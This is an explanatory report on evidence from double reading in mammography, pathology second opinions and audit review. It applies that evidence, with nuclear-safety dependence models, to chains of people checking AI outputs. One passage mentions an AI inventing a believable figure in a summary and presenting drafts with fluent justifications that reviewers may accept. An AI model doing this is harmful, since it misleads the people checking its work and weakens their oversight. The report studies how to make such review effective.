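# What evidence on double reading says about layered human review of AI outputs

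## What is double reading, and why compare it with checking AI outputs?

Double reading is a form of quality control in which a second qualified person examines a case that someone else has already judged. It is the European standard in breast screening. Pathologists use it for many difficult diagnoses, and financial auditors do something similar when a partner reviews an audit before the report is issued. Organisations that use AI systems are now adopting a similar process, in which one person checks an AI's output and then another person or AI checks it again. Medicine and auditing have decades of evidence on what these extra layers catch and on how reviewers behave when they know someone else is also reviewing the case.

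In England, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women for a mammogram, which consists of two X-ray images of each breast, every three years from the age of 50 until their 71st birthday. The programme's official description, *Breast screening pathway requirements*, requires two readers to examine every set of images. Each reader is a radiologist, a breast clinician or a specially trained radiographer who reads at least 5,000 mammograms a year. The first reader looks for signs of cancer and enters a decision in the national database, either to recall the woman for further tests or to return her to routine screening. The second reader then examines the same images and enters a second decision.

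If both readers see nothing suspicious, the woman receives an all-clear letter within two weeks and her next invitation three years later. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Of the 46 English centres described in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), 13 left the decision to a third reader and 33 to a group of two or more. If both readers flag the mammogram, some centres recall the woman at once, while others arbitrate these cases too, to keep recalls down. A recalled woman gets an appointment at an assessment clinic for more imaging, a clinical examination and, where necessary, a needle biopsy.

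Most mammograms never go to arbitration. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed the paired decisions on 401,682 women screened between 2012 and 2014. Their figures for first and later screens add up to 374,753 women passed by both readers, 12,667 flagged by both, and 14,262 on whom the readers disagreed. The readers disagreed more often than they both flagged a case, so the outcome for many women depended on how the centres settled disagreements. The centres recalled 15,979 women, about 4%.

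Review is called blinded when the second reader cannot see the first reader's verdict, as in that study, and unblinded when they can. English screening software can blind the second reader by showing "Entered" in place of the first opinion, but the second reader can change this setting, and many centres do not use it. Cooper and colleagues found that the second reader was blinded for only 34% of women. The issue hardly arises in the United States, where one reader per mammogram is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

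### Pathology and audit

A pathology second opinion is a looser arrangement. One pathologist examines stained slices of tissue under a microscope and writes a diagnosis. A second pathologist looks at the same slides, sometimes before the report reaches the treating doctor and sometimes weeks later, when the patient moves to another hospital. The second pathologist can often see the first report. The diagnosis is also more detailed than "recall" or "all-clear" and can include the tumour's type and grade, so two pathologists can agree that a growth is malignant but disagree about something that changes the treatment.

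Financial audits are reviewed in layers, by rank. A junior auditor, the preparer, tests a set of balances or transactions and writes up the work. A manager reviews the write-up, and the partner who will sign the audit report reviews the main judgements. On some audits, an engagement quality reviewer then evaluates those judgements before the report goes out. The Journal of Accountancy's *Engagement quality reviews*, a guide to the US standard that took effect in December 2025, distinguishes this from a second partner's look at the file because the reviewer can be a manager or an outside accountant, but not a member of the team. In practice, though, inspectors commonly find that one person has signed three checklists that the standards reserve for three different people, according to the same guide.

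In an audit, everyone after the preparer works largely from the file their colleagues have written, whereas a blinded second reader of a mammogram goes back to the images without seeing the first reader's conclusions. Much of this report's argument depends on that difference.

### Counting errors

A miss is a fault that the reviewer passed as sound, and a false alarm is a sound case that the reviewer flagged as faulty. The figures below are invented and describe one reader checking 1,000 mammograms.

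| Invented example | Cancer present | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader flags the mammogram | 8 | 32 (false alarms) | 40 |
| Reader passes the mammogram | 2 (misses) | 958 | 960 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real faults that the reviewer flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound cases that the reviewer passes, here 958 of 990, or about 97%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that prove to be real faults, here 8 of 40, or 20%. A value this low is realistic. In the English data of Cooper and colleagues, only about one recalled woman in five had cancer.

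Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common faults are. If 100 of 1,000 cases are faulty, the same reader will flag 80 real faults and about 29 sound cases, so the positive predictive value rises to 73% with no change in skill. A positive predictive value from screening would therefore need adjusting before it is applied to AI outputs, because an AI system's error rate may be far from 1%.

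A programme that recalled every woman whom either reader flagged would collect the false alarms of both. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) present arbitration, or a discussion between the two readers, as the way to limit those false alarms. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) states that an arbitrator can raise specificity but not sensitivity. Where centres arbitrate disagreements, a cancer that both readers missed never reaches the arbitrator. The arbitrator can dismiss a false alarm, but can also dismiss a correct flag.

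Nobody can identify the two misses in the table when the mammograms are read. Some misses come to light later as interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after a mammogram was read as clear. *Breast screening*, the English programme's guidance on interval cancers, reports that for every 1,000 women screened, readers find about 9 cancers and about 3 more appear in the interval. Not all 3 are misses. At least two reviewers independently re-read the earlier mammogram without looking at the images taken at diagnosis. In about 80% of interval cancers, no cancer is visible on the earlier mammogram. In another 13%, the signs were so subtle that most readers would have missed them, and in the remaining 7%, most readers would have caught the cancer.

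Sensitivity therefore depends on which faults a study counts. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, followed women for 39 months and counted every cancer found at the screen, between rounds or at the next round as positive. Two human readers with arbitration had a sensitivity of 48% for all these cancers and 93% for those that screening had originally found.

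### Anchoring, social loafing and automation bias

Three effects can make a second check less useful than it appears. One is anchoring, in which an earlier verdict influences a later judgement. A second reader who can see that a colleague flagged a mammogram may call a woman back for more tests when, working alone, that reader would have cleared her.

Social loafing, also called diffused responsibility, is the tendency of people to put less effort into a task when they share responsibility for it. A reader who knows that a colleague will examine the same images may search them less thoroughly, trusting the colleague to find anything the first reader misses.

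Automation bias is accepting a machine's output, or its failure to flag anything, without adequate checking. For example, a reader may pass a mammogram as normal because the software marked nothing on it, and miss a tumour that a careful look would have revealed.

Anchoring comes from seeing an earlier verdict, social loafing from sharing responsibility, and automation bias from trusting a machine. Their remedies differ. Hiding the first verdict removes the anchor, but the reviewer still knows that someone else is also responsible. Making one person solely responsible addresses loafing but may not reduce misplaced trust in software. In practice the effects are hard to tell apart. If an employee sees an AI's "no fault found", knows that a manager will check the document afterwards, and approves it in ten seconds, any or all of the three could be the cause.

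Radiologists have an older term, "alliterative error", that overlaps with anchoring. It describes an error in one reading that later readers repeat because they read the earlier report before making up their minds. Cooper and colleagues trace the term to a monograph by Smith on mistakes in radiology.

### Three review chains for AI outputs

A review chain is two or more reviewers, human or AI, who examine the same output before anyone uses it. Three arrangements are most relevant to this report.

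In one arrangement, an AI writes a draft, such as a summary of a patient's notes or a change to a computer program. An employee corrects the draft, and a supervisor approves the corrected version. This is the audit sequence with an AI as preparer. Neither reviewer can be blinded, because each has to see the draft to check it, and the supervisor also knows that the employee has already reviewed it.

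In another arrangement, an AI and a person judge the same case separately and people settle the disagreements. This is English double reading with an AI as one of the two readers. Warren and colleagues tested it on past screening records by keeping the first reader's original decisions, replacing the second reader with an AI, and having 22 human readers arbitrate. Much of the appeal is that it saves labour. They cite a figure that the UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs. The AI halved the number of human screen readings in the cases it could process, though more cases went to arbitration.

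A much larger test of AI in English screening, the £10 million EDITH trial, has just begun. It is due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial opened in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will spread to 30 sites, 张 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. At least one radiologist will still read every image. If the results are good, some mammograms may need only one human reader in future. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

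In the remaining arrangement, an AI reviews the case before a person does. The AI may mark suspicious spots for the human reader, or it may sort cases by risk so that people spend little or no time on the less worrying ones. Another example is an AI that comments on a proposed software change before an engineer opens it. Unlike with separate judgement, the person sees the AI's comments or sees only the cases the AI has passed along.

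An AI with fixed accuracy can do well in one of these chains and badly in another, because the people around it behave differently. The UK's *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021), since withdrawn, said that where an AI prompts a reader, researchers have to measure the two working together, not just the AI's accuracy alone. Even an AI that only removes low-risk mammograms could affect the readers, who would see cancer in a larger share of the remaining mammograms and might come to expect it.

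### How far the comparison holds

Breast screening produces enough data to study rare reading errors. According to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026), the English programme screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers. About 3 per 1,000 women screened develop an interval cancer, and about 7% of these are cancers that most readers would have caught. That is roughly 450 women for each year of screening at current volumes. Screening records also come from everyday clinical practice. An experiment with a few hundred cases would have to add extra faulty cases to study such errors, and the 2021 guidance warned that readers behave differently in test sets of that kind than they do in practice.

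The other advantage is follow-up. The assessment clinic usually resolves false alarms, and many misses surface within three years. Pathology and audit have less follow-up. A wrong diagnosis may come to light only when the disease takes an unexpected course, and a wrong audit judgement only when an inspector reopens the file or the company restates its accounts. Many AI outputs get no follow-up at all, so if someone files a flawed summary, the error is never counted.

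The comparison's biggest weakness is that the tasks differ. A mammogram reader answers what is essentially a yes-or-no question. A long AI-drafted report can contain a wrong number, an invented source and a missing caveat, and two reviewers may each find a different fault. Computing their sensitivity would require a full list of the faults, which rarely exists. Unlike a mammogram, an AI draft may also come with a fluent explanation of why it is right.

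The reviewers also differ. Under the *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, English screening readers train at approved centres, take external tests, and review their own recall rate, positive predictive value and cancer detection rate at an annual appraisal. Few people who check AI outputs at work get feedback of that quality. It is unclear whether this makes a second review of AI outputs more or less useful than a second reading in screening. Less practised reviewers may rely more on an earlier verdict, but they also miss more that a second person could find. The European Commission's panel observed something similar in mammography, where double reading brought more benefit when the readers were not highly experienced.

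## How much should a second check add if the two reviewers err together?

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 80% of the faults the first missed, so the pair misses 20% of 20%, or 4%, of all faults. In general, if reviewers with miss rates q1 and q2 err independently, they both miss a fault with probability q1 × q2.

Independence asks a lot of the second reviewer, who has to be as good at catching the faults that fooled a colleague as at catching faults in general. The faults that fooled a colleague are usually the harder ones. The correlation r measures how far the two reviewers miss the same faults. It is 0 when their misses are independent and 1 when they miss exactly the same ones. If both reviewers have the miss rate q, the probability that both miss a fault is

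q² + r·q(1 − q)

Dividing the pair's miss rate by q gives the second reviewer's miss rate on faults the first has missed, q + r(1 − q). With q = 20% and r = 0.5, this rate is 60%, and the pair misses 12% of faults instead of the 4% it would miss if the reviewers' errors were independent.

The second reviewer in this example misses 60% of the faults the first reviewer missed and 10% of those the first reviewer caught, which is still only 20% of all faults. An employer who tested the two separately would find that each has a sensitivity of 80%, but not whether the pair misses 4% or 20% of faults. To find out, the employer would have to give both reviewers the same faulty cases and count how often both miss the fault.

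As long as either reviewer can flag a case, and working in a pair does not change how they work, the pair cannot miss more than its better member does. Reviewers who miss 30% and 10% would together miss 3% if their misses were independent and 10% at worst. Their misses can also be negatively correlated, in which case the pair does better than independence predicts. For example, a reviewer who is strong on figures and one who is strong on legal wording may rarely miss the same fault.

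### Three ways to combine two verdicts

The gain also depends on how the two verdicts are combined. If either reviewer can flag a case, the pair misses fewer faults than one reviewer would but raises more false alarms. If the reviewers err independently and at equal rates, the pair misses q² of faults and raises false alarms on 2f − f² of sound cases, where q is each reviewer's miss rate and f is each reviewer's false-alarm rate.

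Requiring both reviewers to flag a case has the opposite effect. Either reviewer can now let a fault through, so the pair misses 2q − q² of faults, while false alarms fall to f². Under arbitration, the misses are the q² of faults that both reviewers passed, plus any that the arbitrator wrongly dismisses from the 2q(1 − q) on which they disagreed. The false alarms are the f² of sound cases that both flagged, plus any disputed sound cases for which the arbitrator upholds the flag.

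The table shows the results of adding an equally good colleague to the invented reader from the earlier example, who missed 2 of 10 cancers and raised 32 false alarms per 1,000 mammograms. It covers 10,000 mammograms, 100 of them with cancer, and assumes that the arbitrator dismisses a quarter of the disputed cancers and recalls a fifth of the disputed cancer-free cases.

| Rule | Misses, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Misses, r = 0.5 | False alarms, r = 0.5 |
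|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 20 | 320 | 20 | 320 |
| Either can flag | 4 | 630 | 12 | 475 |
| Both must flag | 36 | 10 | 28 | 165 |
| Arbitrate disagreements | 12 | 134 | 16 | 227 |

Arbitration catches more cancers than a single reader and raises fewer false alarms, though the gains are smaller when the readers' errors are correlated. Letting either reader flag a case catches the most cancers but nearly doubles the false alarms. Requiring both readers to flag a case misses more cancers than a single reader does, so it makes sense only where a false alarm is very harmful.

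The more the two readers' errors depend on each other, the closer every rule comes to the result for one reader. At r = 1 the readers never disagree, so all four rows of the table would be the same. Some figures improve as dependence grows. For example, there are fewer false alarms under the rule that either reader can flag. A programme that tracked only those figures could mistake growing dependence for progress.

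Dependence also limits what a better arbitrator could achieve. With r = 0.5, both readers miss the same 12 of the 100 cancers. These cases never reach arbitration, so even a perfect arbitrator would reduce the misses only from 16 to 12. Dependence also halves the number of disputes, from about 650 to about 330, so a fall in disputes may mean that the readers have improved, or only that they have begun to make the same mistakes.

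### A scale from nuclear safety

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have long had to quantify the dependence between human errors. They estimate how likely operators are to fail at a series of tasks, and multiplying the separate failure rates gives implausibly small answers. One widely used method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), therefore uses five levels of dependence between one action and the next.

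Yang and Park (2026) set out the formulas in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. N is the probability that the second checker would fail if the first checker's failure had no effect on the second's. The table applies each level of dependence to two checkers who would each miss 20% of faults alone.

| Dependence | Second checker's miss rate after a first miss | With N = 20% | Pair misses |
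|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 31.4% | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

All five levels of dependence use the same formula, a + (1 − a)N. The weight a is 0 for zero dependence, 1/20 for low, 1/7 for moderate, 1/2 for high and 1 for complete. As a rises from 0 to 1, the second checker goes from working independently to being certain to fail. When the two miss rates are equal, a equals the correlation r, so high dependence corresponds to r = 0.5 in the earlier examples.

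Dependence between reviewers matters far more when each reviewer misses few faults. If each misses 20%, low dependence raises the share that both miss only from 4% to 4.8%. If each misses 1%, an independent pair misses 1 fault in 10,000, and low dependence multiplies that rate by about 6, moderate by about 15 and high by about 50. A very low error rate calculated by multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates therefore relies almost entirely on the assumption that they err independently.

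The levels rest on expert judgement. As Yang and Park point out, the 1983 THERP handbook gave no documented technical basis for the weights and recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for four decades. THERP's developers chose weights that gave believable answers. They considered evenly spaced levels of about 25%, 50% and 75%, but dropped them because the jump from zero to low dependence was too large.

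Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate the weights from data. They used records of student operators starting up a simulated reactor and counted how often a student who failed one action also failed a later one. The estimated weights for the eight pairs of actions they list ranged from about 20% to 100%, all above moderate dependence.

These estimates are probably too high. Each one depends on one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials, and every pair on the list had at least one joint failure. The calculation also assumes that a student unaffected by earlier errors would fail an action once in 1,000 attempts, but the students failed the earlier action of each pair in 6% to 33% of trials. A more realistic baseline would lower the estimated dependence. The same student performed both actions, so the experiment does not directly show how one person checks another.

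### What the guidance assumes about extra checkers

Analysts at the US nuclear regulator use a simplified method called SPAR-H, which has a specific rule for extra checkers. They should assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high dependence for a third or fourth, unless they can justify less (Whaley and Kelly, 2012, *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*). The person who did the work doesn't count as a checker, so if an AI drafts a document, an employee corrects it and a supervisor approves it, the supervisor is the second checker.

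If three checkers would each miss 20% of faults alone and their errors were independent, 0.8% of faults would get past all three. With the minimum dependence in the rule, the second checker misses 31.4% of the faults that reach them and the third misses 60%, so about 3.8% get past all three (20% × 31.4% × 60%). The third checker catches only 40% of the faults that reach them but takes as many hours as each of the others.

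However, Whaley and Kelly say the rule applies only when the checker stands over the operator's shoulder and the relationship between them matters, for example because they trust each other and the checker has no form to complete. They clarified this because analysts had been applying the rule to any second, third or fourth error in a sequence. Most document reviewers work at a different time from the author, so the SPAR-H minimums are a reason for caution about long chains but cannot serve as an estimate.

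A newer method from the same regulator does not start with fixed levels. In *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis*, Kichline, Xing and Chang (2022) describe how analysts first check whether two tasks share equipment, timing, people, location or a procedure. The analysts then ask how failure at one task would change the conditions for the other, and can dismiss any link that would make no difference.

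If the first failure leaves people with a biased or wrong picture of the situation, analysts add a dependence value of 5%, 10% or 30%, depending on how serious the effect is. The formula for combining this value with the original failure rate is algebraically the same as THERP's, with the value as the weight a. Our two reviewers would together miss 4.8%, 5.6% or 8.8% of faults. Even the highest figure is well below the 12% that THERP gives for high dependence, although several links can apply at once and add up. The two official methods can therefore give considerably different results for the same pair of reviewers, but analysts using the newer one must at least name a reason for the dependence.

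### What if sharing the work makes both reviewers less careful?

So far each reviewer's miss rate has stayed at 20%. With that rate fixed, dependence between the reviewers can eliminate the gain from a second check, but it cannot make the pair worse than one reviewer. If social loafing reduces their effort, however, both miss rates can rise enough that one person working alone would have done better.

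Let x be each reviewer's miss rate when they share the task, and let either of them flag a case. If their errors are independent, the pair misses x² of faults. It loses its advantage over one reviewer who misses 20% when

x² = 0.20, so x = √0.20 ≈ 0.447, or about 45%.

Under high dependence, the second reviewer misses (1 + x)/2 of the faults that the first has missed, so the pair misses x(1 + x)/2. The break-even point is now

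x(1 + x)/2 = 0.20
x² + x − 0.40 = 0
x = (−1 + √2.6)/2 ≈ 0.306, or about 31%.

If two reviewers err independently, each one's miss rate can therefore more than double and the pair will still match one careful reviewer. A highly dependent pair can tolerate a much smaller rise. If sharing the task raises each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 30%, an independent pair misses 9% of faults and a highly dependent pair misses 19.5%, barely better than the 20% one reviewer would miss working alone.

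The margin is even narrower for good reviewers. If two reviewers would each miss 1% of faults working alone, and their errors are independent, each could miss up to 10% when paired before the pair did no better than one of them working alone. If their errors are highly dependent, that limit is just under 2%.

Arbitration also lowers the break-even point, because the arbitrator dismisses some correct flags. With the arbitrator from the earlier table, who dismisses a quarter of disputed cancers, two independent readers no longer miss fewer cancers than a single reader once each misses about 31%. For highly dependent readers, the threshold is about 25%. Either pair would still raise fewer false alarms than a single reader if the readers' individual false-alarm rates had not changed.

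All of this requires both reviewers to slacken. If the first reviewer keeps missing 20% of faults and only the second becomes careless, a pair in which either can flag a fault still catches at least as many as the first reviewer alone. Even a second reviewer who misses 60% of the faults that get through would cut the share missed from 20% to 12%. The danger arises when the first reviewer relies on a later check that is itself cursory. The arithmetic shows only how large a drop in effort would matter, and experiments are needed to measure how much effort people actually withdraw.

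### Why two reviewers miss the same fault

Reviewers can make the same mistakes without influencing each other. In *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026) separate two mechanisms that THERP's levels combine. In one, a common cause makes both people likely to fail. In the other, the first failure changes the conditions in which the second person works. Hard cases, missing information and shared training are common causes, while a visible first verdict changes the second reviewer's conditions.

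Hard cases alone can make two reviewers' errors strongly dependent. Suppose that each reviewer misses 5% of easy faults, which make up 80% of the total, and 80% of hard faults, which make up the other 20%. Each reviewer then misses 20% of faults overall. The reviewers never communicate, and their errors on any given case are independent.

The calculation uses Cheng and colleagues' formula for a common cause. If the first reviewer misses a fault, there is an 80% chance that it was a hard one. The second reviewer misses 80% of hard faults and 5% of easy ones, so the chance of missing this one too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 65%, and the pair misses 13% of all faults. That is slightly worse than high dependence on the THERP scale. In general, the pair's miss rate exceeds q², the rate for independent reviewers, by the variance of the miss rate across faults, so the more the faults vary in difficulty,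 the less a similar second reviewer adds.

Conversely, if the first reviewer catches a fault, it was probably easy to spot, and the second reviewer's chance of missing it falls to about 9%. In Cheng and colleagues' case study of a crew opening a relief valve by hand, success at one step also lowered the estimated risk of failure at the next.

Missing information can be worse, because skill cannot make up for it. A tax adviser who works from a client's list of expenses can correct the client's addition but cannot detect a plausible expense that never occurred. Likewise, if two people check an AI's summary without opening the documents it summarises, neither is likely to notice a believable figure that the AI made up. Kichline and colleagues describe a method in which analysts set the probability of a second failure to 100% when two tasks rely on the same procedure, that procedure probably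 caused the first failure, and nobody has a chance to correct it in between.

Fresh information makes the second check less dependent on the first. Whaley and Kelly give the example of a reactor that lost coolant during a shutdown. Analysts asked whether operators who had failed to notice the falling water level would also fail to inject more water later. They treated the two failures as independent because the falling level would eventually disturb the pumps and set off alarms, forcing the operators to think again. A different crew or a long delay does not guarantee independence, since people in the same organisation may share the same mistaken belief. For a document review, this suggests that giving the second reviewer the original sources may help more than waiting a day or choosing someone from another team.

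Shared training leads people to overlook the same things. Two mammogram readers who learned from the same teaching cases may both mistake an unusual cancer for normal tissue, and AI models trained on similar data may share errors too. How much a second check adds depends on whether the first reviewer misunderstood the case or merely slipped. According to Whaley and Kelly, a misunderstanding makes a later error more likely, but a slip by someone who understands the situation does not. The second reviewer has a fair chance of catching a fault on a page the first skipped by accident, but not one the first missed by applying a rule that the whole department misunderstands.

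If the second reviewer can see the first verdict, anchoring can add to whatever dependence already exists. Blinding removes only this source of dependence. In the invented example of easy and hard faults, the reviewers were blinded from the start and still missed the same 13% of faults. Reducing the remaining dependence would take a reviewer with different training, information or search methods.

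English screening records give a rough idea of how dependent two readers' errors remain when the readings are blinded. In the blinded readings that Quinn and colleagues analysed, both readers flagged 12,667 of 401,682 women. At the programme's usual rates, about 12 per 1,000 women, or about 4,800 of this group, have a cancer that shows up at screening or before the next round. So both readers must have raised a false alarm on at least 7,800 women.

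Each reader flagged about 19,800 women on average. Even if none of those women had cancer, independent readers would have flagged only about 1,000 of the same women, and the actual overlap was about eight times that. Some of the excess comes from pooling centres that recall many women with centres that recall few, and first screens with later ones, but pooling is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The readers were evidently reacting to the same suspicious-looking but harmless features. These counts don't show how often both readers missed the same cancer, because measuring that requires following the women both readers passed.

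## How many errors does a second reader catch in mammography and pathology?

English screening centres record both readers' decisions on every woman, so researchers can count the cancers that only the second reader flagged. In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), a team led by Sian Taylor-Phillips of Warwick Medical School counted these using one year of data on 805,206 women at 33 centres. The first reader flagged 4.76% of the women. Adding those flagged only by the second reader raised the share to 6.19%, and arbitration then cut the share recalled to 4.08%. The centres found 7,055 cancers, 627 (8.9%) of which only the second reader had flagged.

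| | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first reader | 38,295 | 6,428 | 6.0 |
| Flagged by the second reader only | 11,562 | 627 | 18.4 |
| Flagged by either reader | 49,857 | 7,055 | 7.1 |
| Recalled after arbitration | 32,863 | 7,055 | 4.7 |

Second readers flagged about 18 extra women for each extra cancer found, three times as many as first readers flagged per cancer. This would be expected if the first reader had already found most of the obvious cancers. Finding each extra cancer took about 1,280 second readings.

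The second reader flags additional women but still lowers the number recalled, because the second reader also passes many women whom the first reader flagged, which sends those cases to arbitration. Arbitrators dismissed 16,994 women in all. At most 10,935 of them had been flagged only by the second reader, because 627 women in that group were recalled and had cancer. The arbitrators must therefore have dismissed at least 6,059 women whom the first reader had flagged. Some of these may have been flagged by both readers, since some centres also send those cases to arbitration.

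The count of 627 cancers slightly overstates the net gain because it doesn't subtract cancers that the first reader flagged but the arbitrator dismissed. A lone reader would have caught these. The table omits them because they are found only later, between screening rounds or at the next round.

The English share is close to what the profession expects. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, a template for auditing screening units, gives the gain in detection from double reading as approximately 10%. A unit's share could be much higher because its first readers miss more cancers rather than because its second readers are better.

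### What happens without arbitration?

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues studied 99,013 consecutive screens in the southern Netherlands (*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, 2018). Thirteen radiologists read them in blinded pairs, and the programme recalled every woman either reader flagged.

In the Dutch programme, the first reader flagged 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second reader flagged another 612, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 were false alarms. Detection rose from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens, a 13% increase, and false alarms rose from 23.4 to 28.7 per 1,000. The English programme, by contrast, found more cancers than its first readers had flagged and recalled fewer women.

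Dutch second readers flagged 7.5 extra women per extra cancer, compared with 18 in England. Dutch first readers flagged a smaller share of women too, 3.0% against 4.76%. Perhaps Dutch readers were more selective because every flag led to a recall, with no arbitrator to overrule doubtful ones. The second reader's extra recalls were also somewhat less burdensome, since 69% of these women needed further imaging but no biopsy, compared with 59% of those flagged by the first reader.

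The second reading itself was cheap. Coolen and colleagues put the cost of a Dutch screening examination at €66 in 2014, with less than a tenth of that going to the radiologists. If the second reader accounts for half of the radiologists' share, finding each extra cancer cost at most about €4,000 in reading time, excluding follow-up of the extra recalls. Checking an AI's draft can cost more than producing it, so the same gain in accuracy might be harder to justify when reviewing AI outputs.

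### How many cancers do both readers miss?

The share of the first reader's misses that the second reader catches also depends on how many cancers both readers missed. At England's usual rate, about 2,400 of the 805,206 women would have developed an interval cancer. Of these cancers, 7% would have shown earlier signs that most readers would have caught, and 13% would have shown subtle ones.

| Interval cancers counted as misses | Missed by both readers | Share of first reader's misses caught by second | Implied correlation r |
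|---|---|---|---|
| Those most readers would have caught | about 170 | 79% | 0.1 |
| All with visible signs | about 480 | 57% | 0.3 |
| All interval cancers | about 2,400 | 21% | 0.7 |

The top row overstates how many cancers the second reader catches, because it leaves out subtle cancers that both readers missed but includes any subtle ones among the 627. The bottom row includes cancers that nobody could have seen. The middle row is the most useful, and it suggests that the second reader catches a little over half of the visible cancers that the first reader misses. A correlation of 0.3 lies between moderate and high dependence on the nuclear engineers' scale.

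This is a rough estimate. It assumes that both readers miss equal shares of cancers, and it treats every visible interval cancer as one that both readers missed, although arbitrators will have dismissed some that a reader flagged. Most of the centres let the second reader see the first reader's verdict, which may have changed how many cancers the second reader caught.

### Do the extra cancers matter?

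The cancers that only second readers found in England were milder on average. About 31% were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond a milk duct, compared with 22% of the cancers that first readers flagged. The invasive ones were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm across compared with 16.7 mm, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. They also tended to be lower-grade, meaning that the cells looked less abnormal and were likely to grow more slowly.

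Second readers may find dangerous cancers earlier, when treatment is easier, or they may add to overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms. An overdiagnosed woman undergoes treatment without benefit. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a doctoral thesis at Radboud University, cites estimates that up to 10% of the breast cancers found by screening are overdiagnosed, but nobody can tell which ones.

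Small size does not show that the extra cancers were harmless, because a cancer that one trained reader has overlooked is likely to be small whether or not it is dangerous. The extra cancers were also not all mild. Yee's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* reproduces English figures in which about two thirds of the extra invasive cancers were of the middle or highest grade. Of the 61 extra invasive cancers in the Dutch series, 11 had reached the lymph nodes and 9 were of the highest grade. The highest grade was no rarer among these 61 than among the cancers the first reader found, although the lowest grade was more common.

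Interval cancers, which cause symptoms after a clear screen, are a better test because double reading would not reduce them if second readers found only harmless cancers. The European Commission's review pooled three cohort studies covering 235,708 mammograms and found 22% fewer interval cancers with double reading, about 172 per 100,000 screens instead of 220. At least some of the extra catches therefore seem to have mattered. The accuracy studies in the review used film mammograms, which digital images have since replaced, and the review found no estimates of the effect on deaths. Ten members of the expert panel voted to call the benefit small, and nine voted to call it moderate.

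Counting the faults that a second reviewer finds in AI outputs will raise a similar problem. If the first reviewer catches the glaring errors, the second may find many others, most of them minor, so the faults need to be graded by severity as well as counted.

### The lone reader is hypothetical

The "single reading" in these comparisons is the first reader's result from a double reading. First readers knew that a colleague would examine the same images, and in England they also knew that an arbitrator would settle any disagreement. The English researchers said, in comments quoted by Radiology Business, "Readers working alone may operate at a different standard or recall threshold".

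The bias could go either way. Readers working alone might search harder, or flag more women to be safe, because no colleague will catch their misses. The studies would then overstate how many cancers the second reader adds. Readers might also flag fewer women because no arbitrator will dismiss doubtful flags, and double reading would then save fewer recalls than the English figures suggest.

In the English cohort, first readers would have had to find 627 more cancers, an increase of about 10%, to match the pair. By the estimate above, that means catching more than half of the visible cancers they currently miss. Extra care alone would probably not achieve that, though it could account for part of the gain.

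Readers may adjust to what comes after them, though the evidence is indirect. Gommers compared screening records from three countries. Individual readers flagged about as many women in Norway (49 per 1,000) as in England (48 per 1,000), although English readers detected far more cancers. In Norway a consensus meeting reviews every flagged case, while in most English centres two flags lead straight to a recall. Gommers suggests that this difference may make English readers more reluctant to flag. The countries also differ in the ages of the women and the time between screens, so this is only a plausible explanation.

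A cleaner comparison would randomly assign some mammograms to readers who know that nobody else will look at them. Neither the English nor the Dutch study did this.

### Does a different reading order help?

Readers examine mammograms in batches, and in psychology experiments people searching for rare targets often detect fewer of them as time goes on. If two readers take a batch in the same order, both may be tired when they reach the same woman's images, which would make them more likely to miss the same cancers. Reversing the order for one reader would be an easy remedy.

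Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested this in the CO-OPS trial, which also supplied the data for the English cohort. They randomly assigned batches of mammograms to be read by two readers in either the same order or opposite orders, with about half of the batches in each group. The trial included 1,194,147 women at 46 centres, with a median of 35 women per batch.

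Reading in opposite orders made no difference to detection, with cancer found in 0.88% of women, compared with 0.87% when both readers used the same order. The confidence interval excludes a gain of more than about 4 cancers per 10,000 women, which is roughly half of what the second reading adds. The result was the same at the 16 centres where second readers could not see the first reader's verdict, so seeing that verdict does not explain the lack of a gain.

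The remedy failed because readers were as likely to detect a cancer on the fortieth case in a batch as on the first. They did become more selective, flagging 6.4% of women at the start of a batch and 4.6% by the fortieth case. The researchers considered whether the batches were too short for attention to decline, but a batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, and in earlier research the decline was usually complete within 25 to 35 minutes. They suggest that experienced specialists may be less prone to the effect, and note that most earlier studies took place in laboratories, where people's incentives may differ.

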